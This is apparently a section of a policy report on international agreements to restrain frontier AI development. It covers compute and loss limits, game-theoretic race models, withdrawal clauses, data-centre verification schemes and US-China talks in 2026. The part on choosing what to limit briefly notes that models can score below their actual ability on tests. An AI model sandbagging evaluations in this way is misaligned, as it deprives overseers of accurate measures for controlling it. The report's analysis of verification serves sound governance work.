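Once rivals have agreed to limit growth, the Governance Organization is the natural choice among the four institutions to monitor the limit. But most proposals would limit the compute used for training, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that models would keep improving even under a low ceiling on compute, because algorithms and data would get better. The ceiling would slow the shift in power by removing growth in compute as a cause, but that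 may not be the cause that is speeding up.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss instead. Each developer would commit not to go past a given level of loss until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Such a limit would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from more compute. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It also varies with the text a developer uses and how its software divides that text into pieces, so two companies with the same loss may have quite different models.

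Someone would have to devise a measure that rivals could trust. The Safety Project seems suited to this work, with the Commission advising on where to set a limit. Both bodies would then have a role in geopolitical rivalry, which Ho and colleagues did not give them.

### Giving hostages

A state can also make its promise more believable by handing over a hostage, which is something it would lose by breaking the promise. Medieval rulers handed over relatives for this purpose. If the hostage is worth h to A, then A can expect only qF − a − h from breaking the deal later. A will therefore settle for less, and B will fight only if F(q − p) > p + a + b + h. In the first case of the table, the left side is 1.0 and the right side was 0.9 without a hostage, so a hostage worth 0.1 is enough to keep the peace, which is small compared with the 4 at stake in the future.

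For AI, the most likely hostage is computing hardware. Finke describes proposals in which signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. The treaty proposal Plan A also relies on compute as a hostage.

Such a hostage must remain valuable to A after A has become strong. A might no longer need the chips that B could switch off if algorithms improve quickly, or it might have built others in secret. B must also be unable to profit by seizing the hostage while A is keeping its word, so both sides might accept a neutral custodian. None of the four institutions, as Ho and colleagues describe them, would be such a custodian. The Governance Organization comes closest because it would control inputs, but it would need the power to disable chips as well as monitor them. A Collaborative that owned data centres in several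 countries could also serve, provided that its members could not take over the ones on their own territory.

### Sharing gains without adding power

A could instead offer B more, but some concessions change the balance of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he apparently considered necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed. The islands were worth little in themselves, but giving them up would have made it harder for Finland to resist the next demand.

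Powell's analysis suggests that states' inability to promise restraint credibly is most dangerous when a single concession shifts the balance of power a lot. If each concession shifts it only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting the terms without fighting. Handing over the complete parameters of a frontier model might cause a large shift, as might admitting inspectors who learn how to copy the model.

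The Collaborative's purpose is to share the gains from AI, so it is the obvious source of payments that do not work like this. Its members could distribute medicines, energy technology or money that AI has helped to produce. They could also give other countries access to models that continue to run on the leading state's computers. Such access adds little to a rival's military power if the provider controls what the model will do. But the leading state could cut off access later, which is when the declining state in a commitment problem expects to be cheated.

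By contrast, A cannot easily take back chips or model parameters once B has them, but they add to B's power and can help an attacker. The best payments would be hard both to withdraw and to turn into weapons. A power station built on B's territory meets both tests fairly well, as does cash paid in advance. It is unclear whether any government would accept power stations as compensation for losing a race to superintelligence.

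A rising state may sometimes want to increase its rival's power. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them. The neutral coalition that Ho and colleagues imagined, with strong AI of its own, would have a similar effect if it kept the leader from getting too far ahead, but it would also give more actors access to dangerous models.

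### Rules for leaving

Any agreement to hold back needs rules about how it ends, and these determine how suddenly power can shift when it does. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and none of them specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a state may leave before the goal has been reached. The notice required ranges from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. States have used such withdrawal provisions, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and "rogue" states.

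For AI, Finke assumes a five-year agreement, signed by China and the members of NATO, that sets a ceiling on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would draw up conditions for raising the ceiling, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw early because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

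Finke postpones setting the conditions because nobody yet knows how to write good ones. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope would be a much better guide, but it is hard to define. The new organisation could be a branch of the Governance Organization, advised by the Commission. It would propose conditions, and the parties would decide whether to accept them. This respects their sovereignty, but it also lets a state that is eager to race reject both the conditions and the extension.

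The four-month notice period is based on how quickly data centres can be built. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the signatories and starts to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once would be free to respond before the outsider caught up. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt centre takes twelve months.

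This reasoning applies to a threat from outside the agreement, and Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no such threat existed. Between signatories, however, a state worried that its main rival will leave wants long notice so that it has time to prepare. If it needs twelve months to build what its rival can build in four, the rival will pull ahead before it is ready. Faster research makes this worse, because at double speed the rival can make eight months' progress in four.

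A five-year term has a similar weakness. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to all surge ahead on the day it ends. Because everyone would know the date in advance, a state that expected to fall behind would have reason to act before then. Finke also envisages raising the ceiling gradually. Powell's condition gives a reason to prefer this, if each increase is small enough for the states that fall behind to renegotiate before the next.

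## When do leading states prefer racing to restraint?

Raising a ceiling on AI development in small steps helps only if the rivals already want a ceiling. A government that expects to gain by racing while its rival holds back will refuse a ceiling, or agree to one and cheat. Another government may prefer that nobody race, but race anyway because it expects its rival to. These two situations require different institutions, although people call both "the AI race".

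### Three games in one race

Suppose two states each choose between racing to build much more powerful AI and holding back. If only one races, it gains L and the other loses L. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Suppose also, for illustration, that racing can cause a disaster in which each state loses 100, with a probability of 15% if one state races, 20% if both do and zero if neither does. A lone racer's expected payoff is then L − 15, and the other state's is −L − 15. Each state's expected payoff is −20 if both race and 0 if both hold back.

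| Prize (L) | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Best choice | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Hold back: 0; race: −12 | Hold back: −18; race: −20 | Hold back whatever the rival does | Harmony |
| 10 | Hold back: 0; race: −5 | Hold back: −25; race: −20 | Do the same as the rival | Stag hunt |
| 20 | Hold back: 0; race: 5 | Hold back: −35; race: −20 | Race whatever the rival does | Prisoner's dilemma |

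The game changes at L = 5 and at L = 15. Joining a race that the rival has already started raises the risk of disaster by five percentage points, which adds 5 to expected damage, so a state joins if it would otherwise lose more than 5. Starting a race alone adds 15 to expected damage, so a state starts one only if it would gain more than 15.

A state can therefore join a race because it fears falling behind, but it will start one against a restrained rival only if it hopes to gain. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, reaches the same result with a slightly different model. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, any risk of disaster above 10% turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, however bad losing would be for a state. A commenter objected that leaders may value victory more highly than this, because superintelligence might save them from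 dying of old age.

In the stag hunt, a state has to guess whether its rival will hold back. At L = 10, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. That threshold is 10% at L = 6 and 90% at L = 14.

How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on what it would lose by trusting a racer, compared with what it would lose by racing against a rival that would have held back. In the example above, the confidence needed varies from 10% to 90%, even though mutual restraint is always better than mutual racing by 20. This complicates an argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, which holds that verification could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, a state would hold back if it thought there was more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival would too.

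*The Manhattan Trap* also describes a case in which the United States chooses to build superintelligence. The United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling the system. It also believes that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, with a result just as bad as losing control. Building therefore carries a 10% risk, compared with 20% for waiting. An agreement would reverse the choice if it convinced the United States that China's chance of building was below 10%.

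Now suppose the two states in the example disagree about the danger. At L = 10, one believes that racing alone would carry only a 5% risk in its own case, perhaps because it trusts its engineers. It expects to gain 10 − 5 = 5 by racing against a restrained rival, so it races. The other state still puts the risk at 15% and would much prefer that neither raced, but it now does better by racing too (−20) than by being left behind (−25).

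### Which institution would help?

At L = 3, governments only need to understand the danger, and the Commission could explain it to them. At L = 10, each government also needs to know that the other is holding back, so monitoring becomes valuable, and the Governance Organization might do it. Monitoring would not help in the case of the overconfident state, which already expects its rival to hold back and races anyway. That state has to change its mind about the risk, and it would be more likely to do so if its own scientists sat on the Commission.

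At L = 20, a state that has proof its rival is holding back learns only that it can profit by cheating. A penalty of more than 5 for racing alone would turn this game into a stag hunt if it were certain to be imposed. An agreement to share the gains would do the same if it brought L below 15. Such an agreement is closer to the Collaborative's work than a penalty is, but the winner would have to honour it after winning.

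By making the technology safer, the Safety Project could give states a reason to race and so raise the risk of disaster. Suppose its research cuts the risk to 5% when one state races and 10% when both do. If both were already racing, their risk halves. But at L = 10, where they might have been holding back, racing alone now yields 5 and both have reason to race. If both do, the risk rises from zero to 10%.

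Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find this effect, known as risk compensation, in a more detailed model. Two states gain technical knowledge at random intervals. In each period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology or wait, and whether to use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. Making the most powerful version somewhat safer can tempt states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited. Large improvements still reduce the overall risk, but the effect of smaller ones gives the Safety Project a reason to consider when to release its results, and perhaps to work first on making weaker systems safe.

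### What the formal models assume

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give an exact condition for a race between two countries to be a prisoner's dilemma. The first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A cautious country facing one that accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating against a cautious rival exceeds that loss, or (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. Otherwise it is a coordination game like the stag hunt.

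For instance, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the expected harm from accelerating is below 24, both countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Harmony never arises in this model because one country accelerating is as dangerous as two, so caution makes no one safer once the rival has accelerated. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the risk.

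Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find harmony along with three other "worlds". In their model, a state that races to superintelligence and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses causes none. Their formulas can be used to calculate when evenly matched rivals race or pause, assuming the winner takes everything and states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. If a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each does what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9 times, both pause. If one state is well ahead, it pauses over some range of disaster severity while the other races, because cutting corners is the trailing state's only real chance of winning.

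In Roussel and colleagues' model, if both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, and does so safely. A government that expected a moratorium to mean no superintelligence for decades would be giving up more by pausing than it would in the model.

They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly recognise the danger. They cite opinion polls, open letters and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. The polls and letters are better evidence of public concern than of what governments would give up. Chesterman also recounts that governments had already moved away from the language of safety by 2025.

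Neither model covers overconfident states. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work.

### Can information make a race more dangerous?

An older model gives a reason for caution about openness. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and some maximum, then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds another team's success. At the maximum of 1, it minds that as much as a disaster.

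Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to take risks. If it learns that a rival is close behind, it cuts its safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, and when the two are level almost no safety remains. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own when enmity is lower, meaning teams mind each other's success less, and capability counts for little.

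Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, are more favourable to openness in a race for a dangerous military technology. States that learn about their rivals' capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Overall, they run less risk when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead brings a large chance of victory. Those who want to win a race to superintelligence imagine it as about as decisive as a race can be, and if they are right, this exception would apply.

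These results do not count against inspections in general. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, but every team competes, so there are no promises to check. An arms inspector reports whether a state is keeping its promises, but one who walks through a data centre could easily learn how capable the state is too. It would be safer for the Governance Organization to tell governments only whether each state was within the limit, not how capable it was.

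### How much does the gap between rivals matter?

If the United States is ahead, the risk of holding back depends partly on how China keeps up. If Chinese developers relied heavily on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), they would slow down soon after the United States did, and it could pause without losing its lead, but if they could make the same progress alone, they might use the pause to overtake. Distillation would also reduce the benefit of racing, because the winner has less time to exploit a model's abilities when a rival can quickly copy them.

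Narrowing the gap between the leader and a laggard can make a race safer or more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that a capable laggard that is hostile to the leader is most reckless while it is behind. It deploys technology it barely understands because it has little hope of winning otherwise, and it becomes more careful if it catches up. If the two are less hostile, or the laggard is too weak to win even by skimping on safety, it waits, and catching up makes the race riskier. Cutting off Chinese access to American models could therefore reduce the danger or increase it, depending on how hostile China is and how capable it remains.

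*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, this deal can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate. The Collaborative could run such an exchange if the leader could find discoveries to share that would not help the laggard catch up in the technology it had given up.

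### Is there a race to superintelligence?

Countries can compete over AI without racing to superintelligence, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States and China are in such a race. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. The American government has loosened its export controls, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. At least in public, China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in it.

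China appears to care more about using AI throughout its economy than about developing AGI. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that China treats AI as a means rather than an end, and that its leading developers care less about AGI. Its AI+ framework calls AI a "powerful engine of economic development". Xi Jinping has urged the country to "take the lead" in AI, an aim with no end point. According to Werbach, the Biden administration also thought that a country could lead in AI without winning outright. The Trump administration, by contrast, subtitled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race".

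The race would have a finish line if the first state to build superintelligence gained a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that this would require military capability to advance too quickly for others to keep up, and the winner to be able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues note that Fearon, for one, expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, L may be much smaller than the rhetoric suggests.

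If the race has no fixed end, states can also punish cheating later. In one version of Abraham and colleagues' game, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn returns from ordinary progress until it does. Cooperation is easier when steady development brings higher returns and when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. If a country would otherwise gain by accelerating alone, an agreement that holds while AGI seems distant could therefore break down as AGI approaches. Root (2026) argues in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared risks accumulating along the way could instead create conditions for cooperation.

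Some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. This shows one company's ambitions, which can differ from its government's. But adoption and racing are also easier to combine than the contrast suggests, because a country that uses AI widely gains revenue, engineers and data centres that it could later use for frontier development. A government that intended to reach superintelligence first would also have good reason not to announce it.

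The public evidence shows technological competition much more clearly than it shows a Chinese plan to build superintelligence first. American ambitions are more explicit. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in September 2026 Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if this view takes hold. At L = 10, a Chinese government that preferred mutual restraint would start racing once it thought the United States was more likely than not to race, even if the Americans had misread China's intentions from the start.

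## What would an agreement on mutual restraint need?

Two governments that would both rather hold back would still have to agree on what to limit, where the limit starts, how to check compliance, and how to divide the gains so that both accept the result. They would also have to decide how to respond to a breach and what to do about countries outside the agreement. Ho and colleagues wrote mostly about checking compliance. Most of the other issues require the rivals to strike a bargain before an institution can administer it.

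### Choosing what to limit

The United States and China could limit compute, the capabilities of models, research or deployment. Compute is the easiest of these to count. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that chips are physical objects, whereas it is very hard to show that nobody has copied a dataset. But a ceiling on training compute does not stop algorithms from improving, as Finke accepts. It also does not cover the compute that newer "reasoning" models use while answering questions, which may now matter much more than it did.

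A limit on capabilities would target the danger more directly. A government can show that its AI has some ability by demonstrating it, but proving that it has no such AI could require evidence about every model it owns. Models can also score below their actual ability on tests. A limit on research, such as a ban on using AI to improve AI, would slow progress in algorithms too, but inspectors would have to watch scientists and read secret code. Harack and colleagues think monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible. Limits on deployment are easier to check for products sold to the public than for weapons, and they let a state keep building models that it could deploy after leaving the agreement.

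Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a dilemma that applies to all four. States may want to end a costly military competition without giving up the civilian uses of the same technology. The chips that train a model for weapons design could also train one for drug discovery.

The Commission could advise on which limit would best track the danger, and the Governance Organization could write the technical definitions. However, safety standards normally govern how a developer builds a model. Mutual restraint may require a developer not to build a model even if it would pass every safety test, and Ho and colleagues give no institution the authority to make that decision.

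### Choosing where the limit starts

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how much an agreement can depend on what states can observe without inspections. It allowed Britain and the United States equal tonnages of capital ships, the largest warships, and Japan three-fifths as much. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit it and the later London treaty with suppressing competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. Inspectors were unnecessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress.

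The treaty ended because the parties disagreed about the ratio, even though they could all still count the ships. Japan wanted equality and gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended for all parties at the end of 1936.

A limit on AI would raise the same dispute. If the United States is ahead, a freeze preserves its lead, an equal ceiling requires it to give up more than China does, and a fixed ratio gives China the same grievance Japan had. The parties would also need to know how many chips each of them has. Harack and colleagues recommend starting from declarations, because inspectors can check a finite list of concrete claims. The more of its known chips a state can account for, the fewer it can be using for something else, although secret chip production would make that calculation unreliable. The parties would also have to decide whether to count gaming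 hardware, since the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. The Governance Organization could keep a register of declared chips, but it could not tell China what share to accept.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

Rivals should be able to save money by agreeing not to have an arms race. The usual explanation for why they fail to agree is fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. States often refuse because inspectors can learn more than whether the state is complying. For example, inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

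An agreement on mutual restraint needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

A simplified version of their model shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose a state considers a secret weapons programme that costs k. In each period the programme succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the rival detects it with probability τ. Success is worth G more than the state would get after being caught, and keeping the deal is worth up to S more. Leaving out discounting, the state will keep the deal if:

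(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward a state can expect to lose by cheating. It loses this reward even if its weapons programme succeeds, because the new weapons then become known. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

Suppose S = 4, G = 10 and k = 0.4, again only for illustration. If λ is 0.2, the rival needs a 25% chance of detecting the programme. If λ is 0.4, it needs 83%. Doubling the chance that secret work succeeds in each period more than triples the chance of detection that a deal requires. Faster AI research could have this effect.

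Suppose also that any inspection regime with a detection rate above 60% would expose so much that the rival would prefer to attack. The two states can then agree on any detection rate between 25% and 60% in the slower case, but no rate satisfies both in the faster case.

Without this trade-off, states in the model always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. If monitoring is perfect and reveals only whether a state is complying, a state that breaks the deal is no better off than it would have been without one, since its rival can start to respond at once. This conclusion is more optimistic than Powell's analysis of shifting power, but it assumes the deal stops arming altogether, which a ceiling on compute would not do.

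### What happened in past negotiations

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several negotiations. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had hidden the weapons. That office also protected Saddam, and the CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is a strong claim, given that historians explain the war in several ways. Coe and Vaynman's evidence about why Iraq obstructed inspectors is firmer because it includes recordings of Saddam's meetings.

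Between the world wars, the powers that limited battleships failed to limit aircraft. Factories could switch quickly from civil to military planes, so checking compliance would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The same pattern appears in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964. The first SALT agreement succeeded in 1972 because satellites could by then count missiles in fixed silos. Its limits on offensive missiles were to last five years while the two sides negotiated a permanent treaty. They signed a successor, SALT II, in 1979, but it never entered into force.

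Satellites could not reliably track smaller missiles on mobile launchers. In talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide incompetence. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to try an agreement.

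The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) brought regular inspections to long-range nuclear weapons. The last of them, New START (2010), limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. Russia suspended its part in the transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia said it would still observe the limits, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to check. The extension expired in February 2026, and the treaty did not allow another.

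The naval treaty lost a party that rejected its share, and New START lost its inspections when the wider relationship between the United States and Russia collapsed. The monitoring technology did not fail in either case. Harack and colleagues acknowledge a gloomier reading of this history, in which states have never significantly restrained a strategically important weapon that had no substitute. For example, the great powers gave up biological weapons while they had nuclear ones.

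### Could anyone check a data centre?

Data centres are large, take months to build and need a great deal of electricity, so a rival can estimate their size from satellite images and power supplies. But an outsider cannot reliably tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on AI development by spying alone.

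Their report makes four pessimistic assumptions so that its conclusions will hold if circumstances turn out badly:

- Developers can split a large training run among many small data centres and lose little efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of compute yields much more capable AI.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

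The report has three main findings. States could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and with serious effort they could verify rules for data centres within a few years. Technical and political obstacles may prevent agreements on mobile devices in sensitive areas, particularly weapons. Near-term research and policy could make later verification cheaper and safer.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
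|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

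The Safety Project and the Collaborative would mainly share knowledge, provide access and pool resources. States can already verify these activities fairly well. Limits on development depend on the item in the fifth row.

For data centres, Harack and colleagues propose a system that would work much like the sensor at the missile factory:

1. The inspected data centre produces "cryptographic commitments" while it works. These are short strings that fix what the data were without revealing them.
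2. The inspected state later sends the data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and checked.
3. The neutral centre confirms that the data match the commitments and tests whether the work followed the rules.
4. The rival receives the result but never sees the model or the data.

The commitments could come from security features that some leading chips already have, or from new devices attached to the network inside a data centre. These devices don't need to be as advanced as AI chips, so engineers might design and install them in as little as several months of concentrated work. It is unclear how hard and costly this would be at scale. Building new monitoring features into the chips would take years, and neither side could easily prove that the features had no hidden purpose.

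The system checks only data centres that the inspectors know about. States would have to look for others with satellites and spies, as they do now. Armies also have good reason to hide where their chips are, since an enemy could bomb them. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in movable containers, which would carry monitoring equipment while their location stayed secret. The neutral centre would become a prime target for espionage, because both sides' most valuable models would pass through it.

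Timing is the greater difficulty. A "yes" after five years of serious effort is encouraging only if governments start soon and AI doesn't transform the balance of power first. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's research staff will probably arrive in 2027, which would leave much less than five years. Human inspectors could begin less thorough checks sooner, but their visits would reveal more confidential information.

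Ho and colleagues came closest to supplying this part of an agreement. Their Governance Organization could run the neutral centre, and their Safety Project could help design the equipment. The organization would still need the right to install hardware in both rivals' data centres, including some that serve their armies.

### Gains, penalties and outsiders

In Coe and Vaynman's model, dividing the gains is easy because, once cheating is detectable, the monitoring state offers its rival a large enough share to keep it from cheating. Washington and Beijing would have to find something concrete to offer as that share, and the most obvious option is access to chips. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that when officials from the two countries held talks on AI in 2024, the Chinese side objected strongly to American export controls on AI chips,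 while the Americans raised China's misuse of AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips and export controls remained in dispute in November 2026.

Relaxing the controls would give China something it wants, but also increase the compute that the agreement was supposed to limit. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, because negotiators can trade concessions on many issues, including how strict the checks are, how quickly they begin and which hardware they cover. That helps if both governments would settle for less than leadership in AI. The Collaborative could distribute medicines or access to models, but a government that wants to make its own advanced chips would find these a poor substitute.

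In an agreement between two great powers, the main penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying too, which it may be reluctant to do. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the United States usually avoids confronting violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. The history of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers some support for this. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014 but withdrew only five years later. A similar delay over AI could allow a cheating state to train several generations of models. However, the website War on the Rocks warns that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and a small breach may not justify abandoning a useful treaty.

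An AI agreement would therefore need penalties that match the breach. For example, a late declaration could lead to extra inspections, while a large secret training run could allow the other parties to resume training. The Governance Organization could establish the facts, and its members could withhold chips or trade. Neither the organization nor its members would have much leverage over a superpower, so the rivals would have to agree in writing beforehand how each could respond to a breach without ending the agreement.

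Countries outside the agreement could also undermine it. Developers might move to one of them, or its government might buy enough chips to catch up. Ho and colleagues propose denying AI technology or imports to countries that refuse to take part, which could be effective against a small state. But the rivals would first have to agree on whom to exclude, and each has partners it would want to protect. They would also need cooperation from the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) insist in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that cooperation between the two powers should not turn into a "G2" that governs everyone else. Hosting a neutral data centre would give some third countries a more useful role.

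### What have governments agreed so far?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The American account, the White House's *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), leads with economic deals.

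The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

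This promise extends an understanding that Xi and Joe Biden reached in November 2024, that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Even a firm promise of this kind would not restrain development, because a state could train ever more powerful models while still having an officer approve every strike. It would also be hard to check, since Harack and colleagues rate AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable subject.

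The two leaders disagree about rules as well. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened restrictions on chip exports just before the meeting, and that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. They made more progress on communication. In May their governments agreed to hold official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September the leaders agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

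Other governments have mostly issued principles. At the United Nations in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomes the appeals but calls for licences, liability and a halt to the most dangerous development. Guterres's call comes closer to mutual restraint than the declaration does, because pacing would affect how fast companies build, though a Secretary-General has no power to set that pace.

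Britain wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could be useful in a verification system, but the compact as announced sets no ceiling on AI development to verify.

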